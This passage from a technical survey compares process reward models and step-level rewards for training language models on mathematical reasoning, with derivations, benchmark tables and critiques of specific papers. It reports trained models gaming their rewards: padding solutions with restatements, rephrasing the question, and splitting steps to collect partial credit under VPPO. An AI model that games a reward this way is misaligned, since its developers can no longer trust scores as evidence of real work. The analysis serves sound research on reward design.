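$$2H\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\text{sa}}}+\varepsilon_{\text{alg}}$$

where $C_{\text{sa}}$ measures how well that distribution covers every possible policy. (The theorem as printed leaves out a square root; this version follows from its proof.) With 20 steps, $C_{\text{sa}} = 10$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the first term is about 0.13. For text, $C_{\text{sa}}$ can be so large that the bound says nothing.

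Q-values don't have this property. Suppose option A leads to a choice between rewards of 1 and 0, while option B always leads to a reward of 0.8. The reference policy $\mu$ chooses at random, so the value is 0.5 after A, 0.8 after B and 0.65 at the start.

| Score | Route | First step | Second step | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q-value | A, then the right choice | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Q-value | B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
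| Advantage | A, then the right choice | −0.15 | +0.5 | 0.35 |
| Advantage | B | +0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

A learner that maximises summed Q-values picks B and earns 0.8, although it could have earned 1. Each Q-value already includes the expected final reward, so the sum counts that reward twice and favours B for looking better at the first step. The summed advantages differ by 0.2, which is the true difference in reward between the routes. Jia and colleagues construct a similar two-step problem in which a learner that uses Q-values earns 2/3 instead of 1.

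The error can be worse when attempts vary in length. A model with a 90 per cent chance of success would gain another 0.9 every time it restated something it had already established. A reward of 1 for each correct step would also encourage this padding, whereas a harmless restatement has an advantage of zero.

Q-values are misleading only when a learner compares or adds scores from different states. Within one state, the Q-value and the advantage differ by $V(s)$, which is the same for every action, so they rank the next steps identically. In the example, B scores higher on both at the first step. The advantages favour A only when the learner considers the whole attempt.

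The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. If $\mu$ never solves the problem, its advantages are zero until the step that completes a correct answer, so they give no more guidance than a final score.

### Labels from rollouts

Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, made it possible to label steps without human markers. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes the procedure. A language model called the completer continues the solution from a given step several times, and a program checks the final answers. If three of eight continuations succeed, the *soft* label is 3/8, and the *hard* label is 1 because at least one succeeded. Both labels measure value, but developers have often used them as labels of correctness.

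The difference matters when a problem is difficult for the completer. Suppose it succeeds 20 per cent of the time from a certain correct step. There is a 17 per cent chance ($0.8^8$) that all eight continuations fail and the step gets a label of 0. If the completer also recovers from a certain wrong step 20 per cent of the time, that step has an 83 per cent chance of getting a label of 1. More continuations wouldn't separate the two steps, because they have the same value.

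Rollouts also take a lot of compute. At eight continuations per step, a ten-step solution needs 80. OmegaPRM, a later method, needs fewer because it uses binary search to find the first error. It tests a step in the middle of a failed solution, then looks later if some continuations succeed and earlier if none do. For a 16-step solution, this takes about four tests instead of 16. *SCAN* (2025) identifies the compute required and the high share of wrong labels as the two main problems with rollouts. *StepWiser* (2025) uses rollout labels to train a judge that reasons in words before it scores a step.

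### Progress under a separate prover

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue that step scores should measure progress, but under a different policy from the one in training. They call the policy in training the base policy $\pi$ and the other one the *prover* $\mu$. In their method, the weight of a step is

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)+\alpha A^{\mu}(s,a)$$

where $\alpha$ sets the importance of the prover's advantage.

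The base policy isn't useful as its own prover. On average, $Q^{\pi}$ and $A^{\pi}$ produce the same training update, so adding $\alpha A^{\pi}$ only multiplies that update by $1+\alpha$.

A very strong prover doesn't help either, because it can succeed from almost anywhere and its chance of success hardly changes from step to step. A very weak one fails from almost anywhere. One way to adjust the strength is to let the base policy make $K$ attempts and keep the best one. If one attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and a perfect checker picks the best, the prover succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$. Suppose the base policy is choosing between two next steps:

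| Prover | Success after step 1 | Success after step 2 | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.42 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

The best-of-4 prover separates the steps most clearly. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much one update improves the base policy. The bound rises with the variance of the prover's advantages across the steps the base policy might take, and falls if the prover and the base policy rank those steps in opposite ways. So a prover weaker than the base policy can still be useful.

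The experiments used mathematics problems and Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. The models used beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps those with the highest scores. For the 2B model, the best-of-4 prover beat both best-of-2 and best-of-32 at every beam size. For the 27B model, the 9B model was a better prover than the 27B model itself. Beam search with progress scores was more than 8 per cent more accurate than using an outcome reward model to pick among complete solutions.

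Beam search compares steps taken from different states, so ranking them by Q-value causes the same problem as summing Q-values. In one of the paper's examples, a step lowers one partial solution's chance of success by 0.05, while another step raises a different solution's chance by 0.20. A search by Q-value alone keeps the first step because it started from a better position. Setlur and colleagues also saw the padding problem in practice. When they trained models on the Q-values of strong provers, the models learned to only rephrase the question.

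Jia and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover the weight above, although they present the theorem as a guarantee for this approach. This is because the theorem adds up the advantages over a whole attempt, and the weight includes only the current step's advantage. In the two-option example, suppose the base policy has learned to make the right choice after A, while the prover still chooses at random. A's weight is $1-0.15\alpha$ and B's is $0.8+0.15\alpha$, so training favours B whenever $\alpha$ is above 2/3. The prover and the improved base policy rank the two options in opposite orders, and Setlur and colleagues' bound becomes weak when that happens.

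### Step scores from an outcome-trained model

A developer can also get step scores without any rollouts from intermediate steps. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, train a language model $\pi_\theta$ on whole solutions labelled right or wrong. The score of a solution $y$ is the one that DPO uses, $r(y)=\beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$, where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training. The same ratio for only the first $t$ steps satisfies

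$$q_t=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_{\le t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{\le t})}=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\Big[e^{r(y)/\beta}\,\Big|\,y_{\le t}\Big]$$

So $q_t$ is a kind of average of the scores that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ would get if it finished the solution. It lies between the ordinary average, which it approaches as $\beta$ grows, and the maximum, which it approaches as $\beta$ shrinks. If two completions are equally likely and score 1 and 0, $q_t$ is 0.62 for $\beta = 1$ and 0.97 for $\beta = 0.05$, the $\beta$ used in the experiments. A step's score is $q_t-q_{t-1}$, which measures progress. The resulting model is called an *implicit PRM*.

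Yuan, Li and colleagues argue that $q_t$ should be more accurate than rollout labels because it lies between hard labels, which overestimate a step's value, and soft labels, which underestimate it. But the equation holds for any two language models, trained or not, since it only uses the fact that the probabilities of all completions add up to one. The "reward" in it is the model's own score, which may not match whether the answer is right, so the step scores are only as good as the model's fit to the outcomes.

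The researchers tested the method by using each reward model to choose the best of 4, 16 or 64 solutions to MATH problems from three generators. The implicit PRM trained with DPO averaged 50.4 per cent, compared with 47.8 per cent for their version of Math-Shepherd. A variant trained with a cross-entropy loss averaged 48.4 per cent, and Math-Shepherd used about 39 times as much computation as this variant. Adding rollout labels to the DPO version did not improve it. However, choosing by the log-probabilities of the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave 45.8 per cent even without this training, and the researchers checked only final answers. The results show that implicit PRMs can choose good solutions with relatively little computation, but not that they can find the step where a solution goes wrong.

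*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes PRIME, which uses an implicit PRM during reinforcement learning and updates it with the policy's latest attempts.

### Matching successful attempts and charging for drift

Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL*, score a step by comparing past successes with past failures. The reward is

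$$r^{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\text{clip}\Big(\log\frac{w^{+}(s,a)}{w^{-}(s,a)}\Big)$$

where $r^{\text{out}}$ is the outcome reward, $w^+$ and $w^-$ are the shares of successful and failed attempts that took action $a$ in state $s$ at that point, and clipping keeps the logarithm between $-\beta$ and $\beta$. If 30 per cent of successes and 10 per cent of failures include a certain action, the logarithm is $\ln 3$, or 1.1. When there are too many states to count, a classifier trained to tell the two groups apart supplies the ratio.

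By Bayes' rule, this logarithm is the log-odds of success after the action minus the log-odds of success overall, so it measures value on a different scale. The paper proves that if transitions are deterministic, the best policy under the new reward is also best under the outcome reward. In that case, an action that has led to success once can do so again, so no policy gains by collecting step rewards and then failing.

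Without that assumption, the guarantee can fail in the same way as for Q-values. Suppose the 0.8 for option B is an 80 per cent chance of success, and choices in the past attempts were random. At the first step, the logarithms are −0.62 for A and 0.77 for B. At the second step, they are the maximum, $\beta$, for the right choice after A and 0.77 after B. With $\beta = 1$, the learner prefers B whenever $\lambda$ is above about 0.17.

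Tsao and colleagues tested the method on robots, where it roughly doubled the training speed of one large pretrained control model. Text generation has deterministic transitions, but the same partial text rarely occurs twice, so the method's success there would depend almost entirely on how well the classifier generalises.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, assign a different kind of credit. GRPO often includes a penalty, known as a KL penalty, for drifting away from a reference model. The usual version charges each token only for its own drift, although an early token also affects how far later ones drift. Let $d_j$ be the drift at token $j$, which is the logarithm of its probability under the current model divided by its probability under the reference model. In an attempt of $T$ tokens, the paper derives the following weight for token $i$:

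$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}}-\beta\,\big(d_i+d_{i+1}+\cdots+d_T\big)$$

Suppose three tokens have drifts of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Their charges are 0.08, 0.07 and 0.02, so most of the first token's charge comes from the drift of the tokens after it. Tokens in the same attempt now get different weights, but the charge measures neither correctness nor the chance of success. The part of the weight that depends on the answer, $A_i^{\text{GRPO}}$, is still the same for every token in the attempt.

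### How accurate the labels are

In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) at Alibaba's Qwen team trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on labels from rollouts, from a larger language model acting as a judge, and from people. They tested each PRM in two ways. On ProcessBench, it had to find the first wrong step or recognise that there was none. In the best-of-8 test, it had to choose one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether that solution's final answer was correct.

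ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, according to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025). Its F1 score is the harmonic mean of accuracy on solutions with an error and accuracy on solutions without one, so a PRM that never reports an error scores 0.

| Source of labels | Labelled solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rollouts (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
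| Rollouts (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Model judge | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

Human labels gave the best error detection with the least data, but they came with different problems and solutions, which may account for some of their lead. The comparison between the judge and the Qwen team's rollouts is the best controlled, because both labelled the same solutions.

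The rollout results depended strongly on problem difficulty. On grade-school problems, the PRM trained on the Qwen team's rollouts beat the one trained on human labels by 74.0 to 68.2. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, it scored 19.8, while the PRM trained on human labels scored 44.3. It recognised only 54 per cent of the error-free solutions there, while the PRM trained on the judge's labels recognised 95 per cent. This fits the earlier calculation, in which a completer that often fails from correct steps causes those steps to be labelled as wrong.

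The best-of-8 test reverses the order of the last three rows. The differences are small, and a majority vote did better than all four PRMs, at 66.2 per cent. But Zhang, Zheng and colleagues found a reason for the reversal. Models often reach the right answer through faulty steps, more often on harder problems, and a PRM that penalises those steps can lose points in a test that counts only answers. The researchers checked this on the ProcessBench solutions that contain an error but end in the right answer. The PRM trained on Math-Shepherd's data located the error in 4 per cent of these solutions on average, and the one trained on human labels in 38 per cent.

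The best way to combine step scores also differed. For PRMs trained on rollouts, the last step's score was the best guide to the whole solution. For those trained on human or judge labels, multiplying the scores or taking the lowest worked better. This fits the definitions, because an estimate of eventual success already takes the earlier steps into account, whereas the probability that one step is correct does not.

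To improve the labels, the researchers kept only solutions for which the rollouts and the judge agreed on where the first error was. About 40 per cent of the data remained, and a PRM trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all the judge's labels. They used the same method with more data to train Qwen2.5-Math-PRM.

| Model | Type | ProcessBench F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| o1-mini | general model, asked to find errors | 87.9 |
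| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM, filtered labels | 78.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM, filtered labels | 73.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | general model, asked to find errors | 71.5 |
| Gan and colleagues, 4B | PRM, human labels and outcomes | 65.8 |
| GPT-4o | general model, asked to find errors | 61.9 |
| EurusPRM-Stage2 | implicit PRM | 31.3 |

The other results are from January 2025, and Gan and colleagues' is from September 2026. Their PRM is smaller than the Qwen team's and was trained on only a fifth of PRM800K, together with outcome labels. It scored 58.3 with human labels alone and 56.2 with outcome labels alone, so the two kinds of label complement each other. The implicit PRM's low score supports the doubt about judging step scores by final answers. The model that finds errors best in the table is a general reasoning model from 2024 that wasn't trained as a PRM, and general models have improved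 greatly since.

ProcessBench tests only whether a PRM can judge correctness. A PRM can do badly on it and still estimate the chance of success well, which may be all a search needs. The benchmark also doesn't penalise a PRM for giving full credit to a step that only restates the question. PRMBench, another benchmark for PRMs, includes redundant steps among the errors it tests.

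## Whether step-level rewards improve trained models

A process reward model (PRM) that finds errors well may still be a poor reward for training. Developers use step scores to pick the best of several finished answers, to train the model that writes the answers, and to reduce faulty reasoning behind right answers. Success at one of these uses is weak evidence of success at the others. Unlike picking among finished answers, training changes the model, moving it towards whatever the PRM scores highly, including any faulty steps. A test that checks only final answers can't show whether the reasoning improved.

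### Faulty reasoning behind right answers

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first broad comparison of the two kinds of supervision for language models. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, the set of grade-school problems. They measured *final-answer error*, the share of problems the model gets wrong, and *trace error*, the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. In one such solution, the model correctly doubled a daily total of six face masks to cover two days, but explained that "there are 2 days in a day".

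The paper's summary reports a fall in trace error from 14.0 to 3.4 per cent. The first figure is for PaLM, an earlier model that answered after seeing a few worked examples, and the second is for a model that learned from an outcome reward model (ORM), so the fall does not show the effect of process supervision. The matching model that learned from a process reward model (PRM) had a trace error of 3.8 per cent.

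In all the study's reinforcement learning, the model wrote 96 attempts at a problem and learned to imitate the one a reward selected as best. The PRM version did this one step at a time. At test time, the model again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model picked the answer.

| Training | Picks the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers only | vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
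| Human-written solutions | vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human-written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human-written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| ORM, no human solutions | ORM | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Human solutions, then ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The top two rows give the clearest comparison. Imitating human solutions, which provides a target for every step, barely changed the final-answer error but cut the trace error by more than 40 per cent. It also required hundreds of tokens of human writing per problem, while a final answer takes one to four.

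Selection also had a large effect. When an ORM replaced the vote, the trace error of the model trained on human solutions fell from 11.4 to 4.4 per cent without further training of that model. The ORM had learned only from final answers, yet its predictions after each step agreed with human step labels 85 per cent of the time and with the correctness of the final answer only 77 per cent of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where faulty reasoning rarely leads to the right answer.

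The differences between the ORM and PRM rows are too small to interpret. Raters checked 200 solutions per model, and the 3.4 per cent could be anything from 0 to 6.8 per cent, depending on whether both raters or only one had to find an error. The PRM also learned from far less data, with 1,560 labelled solutions, while the ORM had 96 automatically graded attempts for each of about 7,000 problems.

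The error rate when the model writes a single answer, always choosing the most likely next token, shows the effect of training without selection. It was 41.1 per cent after imitation of human solutions. Further training lowered it to 35.0 per cent with final answers, 34.4 per cent with the PRM, and 31.2 per cent with the ORM. By this measure, training with human step labels was barely better than training on final answers.

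### Picking among finished answers

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, tested process supervision with much more data. They collected PRM800K, a set of about 800,000 human step labels on 75,000 solutions to MATH competition problems. They trained a PRM and an ORM from GPT-4 and used each to choose among up to 1,860 solutions per problem. The PRM picked a correct answer for 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems. It beat both the ORM and a majority vote, and its lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the PRM was right on 72.9 per cent, the ORM on 63.8 per cent and the majority vote on 61.3 per cent.

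The 78.2 per cent result shows only that a PRM can be good at choosing among solutions. The researchers deliberately did no reinforcement learning on the model that wrote the solutions, so the result is not evidence for training with step rewards, although it is sometimes taken as such.

The two reward models also had different training data. The human labellers mostly saw convincing wrong solutions, while the ORM learned from a random sample about ten times as large. Lightman and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with smaller models, using the large PRM in place of human labellers. They trained reward models on identical solutions with three kinds of label:

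- whether each step was correct, up to the first error
- whether the large PRM judged the whole solution correct
- whether the final answer was right

Step labels gave the best results at every dataset size. Whole-solution judgements came next, and final-answer checks did worst because they count a solution as correct even when faulty reasoning happens to reach the right answer. Step labels therefore help both by identifying such reasoning and by showing where an error occurred.

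The results also suggest why Uesato and colleagues saw little difference between their reward models. Reward models trained on a small number of step labels perform about as well as those trained on a large number of outcome labels, and the advantage of step labels appears when they are plentiful. Even then, a PRM has to beat a majority vote, and none of the four PRMs in the Qwen team's comparison did.

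### Why DeepSeek trained on final answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by DeepSeek-AI, made the best-known case against using PRMs in training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and the required format. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent.

The report lists PRMs among DeepSeek's unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons:

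1. It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
2. It is hard to tell whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
3. A learned PRM leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model scores well without doing the task well. Retraining the PRM to prevent this takes more resources and complicates training.

DeepSeek adds that its failures don't mean such methods can't work. It gives reasons for its choice but doesn't report a measured comparison of models trained with and without a PRM.

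The third reason applies to any learned reward model, and DeepSeek also avoided learned ORMs for reasoning tasks. It did use a learned model of human preferences for helpfulness in the last stage of training R1, but only for the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because it found that longer use could lead to reward hacking.

Researchers have since found ways to address each problem. They define steps by asking the model to number them, or by cutting the text where the model is least certain of the next token. Some locate only the first error instead of grading every step, and others measure how much each passage raises the probability of the known answer. To reduce reward hacking, they limit how step scores can affect training, or keep updating the PRM as the model changes.

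### How padding changes a score

How a developer combines step scores determines whether padding a solution increases its reward. Suppose a PRM gives the three steps of a wrong solution scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and the model then learns to add five harmless steps, such as restating the question, that each score 0.9.

| Solution's score | Without padding | With padding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 2.0 | 6.5 |
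| Average | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Product | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Lowest step | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Summing the step scores rewards padding without limit. Averaging them limits the reward but still lets safe steps hide the error. Multiplying them penalises every step that scores below 1, so it could encourage a model to leave out necessary reasoning. Using only the lowest score avoids rewarding extra safe steps, which is the idea behind *Stop Summation* (2025), which Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite in *Save the Good Prefix*. With this method, however, one false alarm from the PRM can ruin the score of a sound solution.

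Liu, Yu and colleagues added a solution's average PRM score to its final-answer reward. Accuracy was 1.4 to 3.1 percentage points lower than with ordinary GRPO in all three models they trained. They didn't establish whether padding was the cause. The average also rewards plausible steps in solutions with wrong answers, which could lower accuracy even without padding.

### Penalising only what follows the first error

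Liu, Yu and colleagues propose VPPO, which uses the PRM only to find the first wrong step. PRMs are better suited to this than to scoring steps, because researchers can usually check the PRM's choice against a definite answer, whereas nobody knows whether a step should score 0.6 or 0.7.

The researchers first checked whether failed attempts contain useful steps. Of 3,000 wrong solutions, 88 per cent had at least one correct step before the first error, and on average the correct opening made up 34 per cent of the steps. On eight of the 30 questions in the 2025 AIME, all 32 of the model's attempts failed, but it found the right answer at least once when it continued from the correct opening of a failed attempt. The model got 32 new tries from each opening, or up to about a thousand per question, so some of those successes might have come from the extra attempts alone.

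In VPPO, every token of a correct solution gets a value of 1. In a wrong solution, tokens before the first error get 0.5 and the rest get 0. The algorithm averages these values within each solution, then across the group, and subtracts the group average from every token's value.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the four-step puzzle, and every failure resembles 3‑1‑5‑4, with two correct steps before the error. If all steps have the same length, the tokens get these advantages:

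| Successes out of four | Right solution | Correct opening of a wrong one | From the first error onwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | – | +0.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | +0.56 | +0.06 | −0.44 |
| 3 | +0.19 | −0.31 | −0.81 |

With ordinary GRPO, the top row would be all zeros. VPPO still encourages the correct opening and discourages what follows, so the model can learn from questions it never answers correctly. When most attempts succeed, even the correct opening gets a penalty, though a smaller one than the error gets. For a model already trained to follow instructions, the researchers set the penalties on correct openings to zero.

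Liu, Yu and colleagues also prove that VPPO can save an exponential number of attempts. They consider a problem shaped like a tree with $H$ levels, in which few paths are correct. Leaving out logarithmic factors, standard training needs at least order $2^H/H$ attempts with final rewards, but at most order $H$ with rewards for correct openings. The saving arises for the same reason as with first-mistake feedback in the four-step puzzle. In practice, it depends on how often the PRM correctly locates the first mistake.

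The models learned to exploit this reward too. VPPO recognises steps by the labels "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on. A model could split a large step containing an error into many small ones, so that more of the text came before the error and earned a reward. In the experiments, the number of steps rose sharply. The researchers then withheld the reward from the last part of each correct opening, making that part as long as the question. This kept the number of steps much lower and improved accuracy, but they acknowledge that the cut-off is a rule of thumb and that the method still depends on the step labels.

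### Centring scores among wrong answers

A wrong solution can be fluent and mostly correct. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) describes a case in which a model had to maximise an expression with four variables. The model wrongly assumed that all four were equal, then worked neatly to the wrong answer, 3/4. The PRM-based score for the whole solution was 0.736. Used as an ordinary bonus, that score would encourage the model to repeat the solution.

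Their method, PROGRS, subtracts the average score of the wrong attempts at a question from each wrong attempt's score. Here that average is 0.643, so the solution gets a bonus of only 0.093 for being slightly better than the average failure. The average bonus for a wrong answer is therefore zero, but the PRM can still rank the failures, even when every attempt at a question is wrong. Correct solutions keep their full scores.

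The researchers used PROGRS to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on the hardest MATH problems, with a fixed 7-billion-parameter process reward model (PRM). They compared it with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, which rewarded final answers alone. On the MATH-500 test set, PROGRS scored 74.9 per cent with eight attempts per question. DAPO scored 68.4 per cent with eight attempts and 69.7 per cent with sixteen.

Without centring, PROGRS reached 67.8 per cent, less than either baseline. Its solutions to the 2025 AIME also grew from an average of 1,157 to 1,274 tokens while accuracy fell, as one would expect if the model were writing to get high scores from the PRM. PROGRS also lowers a solution's score when the PRM's scores for neighbouring steps vary widely, and removing this rule reduced accuracy to 71.8 per cent.

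Subtracting the same number from every attempt would reduce noise without changing the average training update, which is what Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue centring does. But they subtract it only from wrong attempts, which pushes the model away from wrong answers and so works as an extra reward for right ones. Their results support this interpretation. With four attempts per question, subtracting one average from all attempts, right and wrong, gave 63.8 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 74.1 per cent for PROGRS. Replacing the PRM with a fixed bonus for right answers would help show how much of the gain comes from step scores.

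### Step scores from known answers

A developer who knows the right answer can score steps without a PRM. In *GRPO-VPS*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut each solution into segments at points where the model's next-token predictions were uncertain. At the end of each segment, they appended the right answer and measured the probability the model assigned to it. A segment's score is the change in that probability over the segment. This takes one extra pass over each solution and no additional rollouts.

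Suppose the probability starts at 0.10, then goes to 0.40, 0.25 and 0.90 after three segments, so the segments score +0.30, −0.15 and +0.65. The method multiplies these scores by 1.2 and adds them to the attempt's ordinary advantage. If this attempt is right and half the group's attempts are right, that advantage is 0.5, so the segments get 0.86, 0.32 and 1.28. The model still learns to repeat the unhelpful second segment, but less strongly than the others.

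The final-answer reward remained essential. Accuracy on MATH problems was 72.0 per cent after training with both signals, 68.8 per cent with final answers alone, and 50.1 per cent with segment scores alone. Segment scores reward text that makes the right answer more probable, but they don't directly reward the model for giving that answer.

Wang and colleagues also compared their scores with human labels from PRM800K. Of the segments their method classed as good, people had labelled 74 to 77 per cent as good, depending on the model. But about 73 per cent of all steps in PRM800K are correct, so this is weak evidence that the scores identify sound reasoning.

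PRIME (2025) keeps updating an implicit PRM during training, using only answer checks. No one has to label new steps, which addresses DeepSeek's objection that retraining a PRM takes a lot of resources. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) points out that training fits the total score of a whole solution, while developers use the scores of its parts. Step scores of 2 and −1 have the same total as 0.5 and 0.5, so a good fit to final answers doesn't ensure that either step has the right score. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) adds that PRIME works only for tasks whose outcome is either right or wrong. The paper's version for agents learns from comparisons between pairs of attempts at the same task.

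Wang and colleagues tested a public 7-billion-parameter model that another team had trained with PRIME. It averaged 50.1 per cent on four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.2 per cent for their own GRPO model. The PRIME model did better on three of the four but much worse on the 2024 AIME, where it scored 15.0 per cent and the GRPO model scored 30.0 per cent. Since two teams trained these models separately, the comparison is weak evidence about PRIME as a method.

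### Comparing the gains

Several of these studies trained both a smaller and a larger model. The table below gives average accuracy on mathematics benchmarks, first after training on final answers alone, then after training with step scores. The sets of benchmarks differ, so only the changes can be compared across rows. For PROGRS, the figures are averages over its six benchmarks, and the baseline is the better of two outcome-only ones.

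| Use of step scores | Smaller model | Larger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average PRM score added to the reward | 33.7 → 31.8 (4B) | 36.6 → 35.2 (8B) |
| Partial credit for steps before the first error | 33.7 → 32.4 (4B) | 36.6 → 35.0 (8B) |
| GRPO with the Skywork PRM | 41.0 → 40.7 (1.5B) | 51.2 → 52.0 (7B) |
| TreeRL | 55.0 → 55.1 (1.5B) | 66.3 → 66.9 (7B) |
| VPPO | 33.7 → 35.4 (4B) | 36.6 → 38.0 (8B) |
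| GRPO-VPS | 41.0 → 43.6 (1.5B) | 51.2 → 52.3 (7B) |
| PROGRS | 31.5 → 35.6 (1.5B) | 42.6 → 42.1 (7B) |
| AttnRL | 55.0 → 57.2 (1.5B) | 66.3 → 68.7 (7B) |

The top four rows are the studies' baselines. They brought little or no gain, and two of them made results worse. Like VPPO, the partial-credit method finds the first error, but it gives the same extra reward to every token of the wrong solution, including the error itself. On an instruction-tuned 4B model, it scored 43.1 per cent, compared with 42.9 per cent for GRPO and 44.8 per cent for VPPO. This suggests that step scores help more when training applies them to the right steps.

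The bottom four rows show each study's own method, which its developers had more reason to tune. Most of the gains are between one and three percentage points, and some depend heavily on small tests. VPPO's gain of 1.4 points on the 8B model is an average over eight benchmarks, but about two-thirds of it comes from one competition, HMMT February 2025, where accuracy rose from 5.4 to 12.9 per cent. On two of the other seven benchmarks, VPPO did slightly worse than GRPO. VPPO's result was stronger with repeated sampling. With 128 attempts at each AIME question, the 8B model answered 59.9 per cent of the questions correctly at least once after VPPO, compared with 53.3 per cent after GRPO.

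PROGRS has no consistent advantage in the larger model. It still leads on MATH-500, by 81.5 to 77.3 per cent, but the better outcome-only baseline leads on AMC 2023, another school competition, by 66.0 to 57.0 per cent. With four attempts per question, the 7B version of PROGRS scored 70.9 per cent on MATH-500, lower than the 1.5B version's 74.1 per cent. A larger model from the same family would normally score higher, so training results may vary considerably from run to run.

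*Attention as a Compass* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces AttnRL, which, like TreeRL, scores intermediate steps with rollouts. AttnRL chooses those steps by how strongly the model later attends to them. It also filters out easy problems and discards attempts that provide no training signal. TreeRL uses the same kind of step scores without these changes and barely improves on GRPO, so most of AttnRL's gain probably comes from better sampling rather than the step scores themselves.

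Unequal resources complicate the comparisons further. VPPO and PROGRS use a 7-billion-parameter PRM whose training labels came partly from a larger language model. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained with PROGRS therefore benefits from the judgement of much stronger models, while the baseline is trained only on whether its answers were right. Scoring also takes computation. Liu, Yu and colleagues report that VPPO adds about 10 per cent to the running time, but the efficiency figures for PROGRS don't fully account for the PRM. A fairer baseline would use the same computation for more attempts or longer training. In the AttnRL study, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained for a long time on outcomes alone averaged 56.5 per cent, close to AttnRL's 57.2 per cent.

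Baselines can also be weak. On the Minerva benchmark, PROGRS scored 22.1 per cent and DAPO scored 18.8 per cent, but the reported scores for two other methods with step rewards were 30.0 and 28.6 per cent from the same starting model.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, but Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B on questions from subjects such as physics, business and economics. GRPO-VPS beat GRPO on four general benchmarks by 1.6 to 3.6 points. On MMLU-Pro, which covers 14 subject areas, GRPO-VPS averaged 54.4 per cent and GRPO 52.7 per cent. These tasks still had known answers. None of the studies shows whether step scores help when nobody can check the result, which is when developers would find them most useful.

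No model in the table has more than 8 billion parameters, so the results don't establish whether a leading laboratory would gain from step scores. DeepSeek's decision involved a far larger model, but DeepSeek didn't publish a comparison. Zhang's survey describes a growing reliance on outcome rewards, which suggests that gains of this size haven't changed common practice.

### Better answers with worse reasoning

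The training studies in the table report final accuracy, which doesn't show whether the steps behind right answers are sound. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, examined both accuracy and the soundness of the steps. They compared five rewards for training Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K. The process reward was the share of the model's steps whose results matched calculations in a human-written solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The outcome reward was 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise.

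| Reward | Final-answer accuracy | Share of valid solutions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No training | 33.1% | 0.56 |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 0.40 |
| 10% process, 90% outcome | 49.3% | – |
| 50% process, 50% outcome | 57.4% | – |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 0.60 |
| Process only | 63.7% | 0.22 |

Accuracy covers all 1,319 test questions, while validity, meaning that the reasoning contains no contradictions or unsupported jumps, covers only 45.

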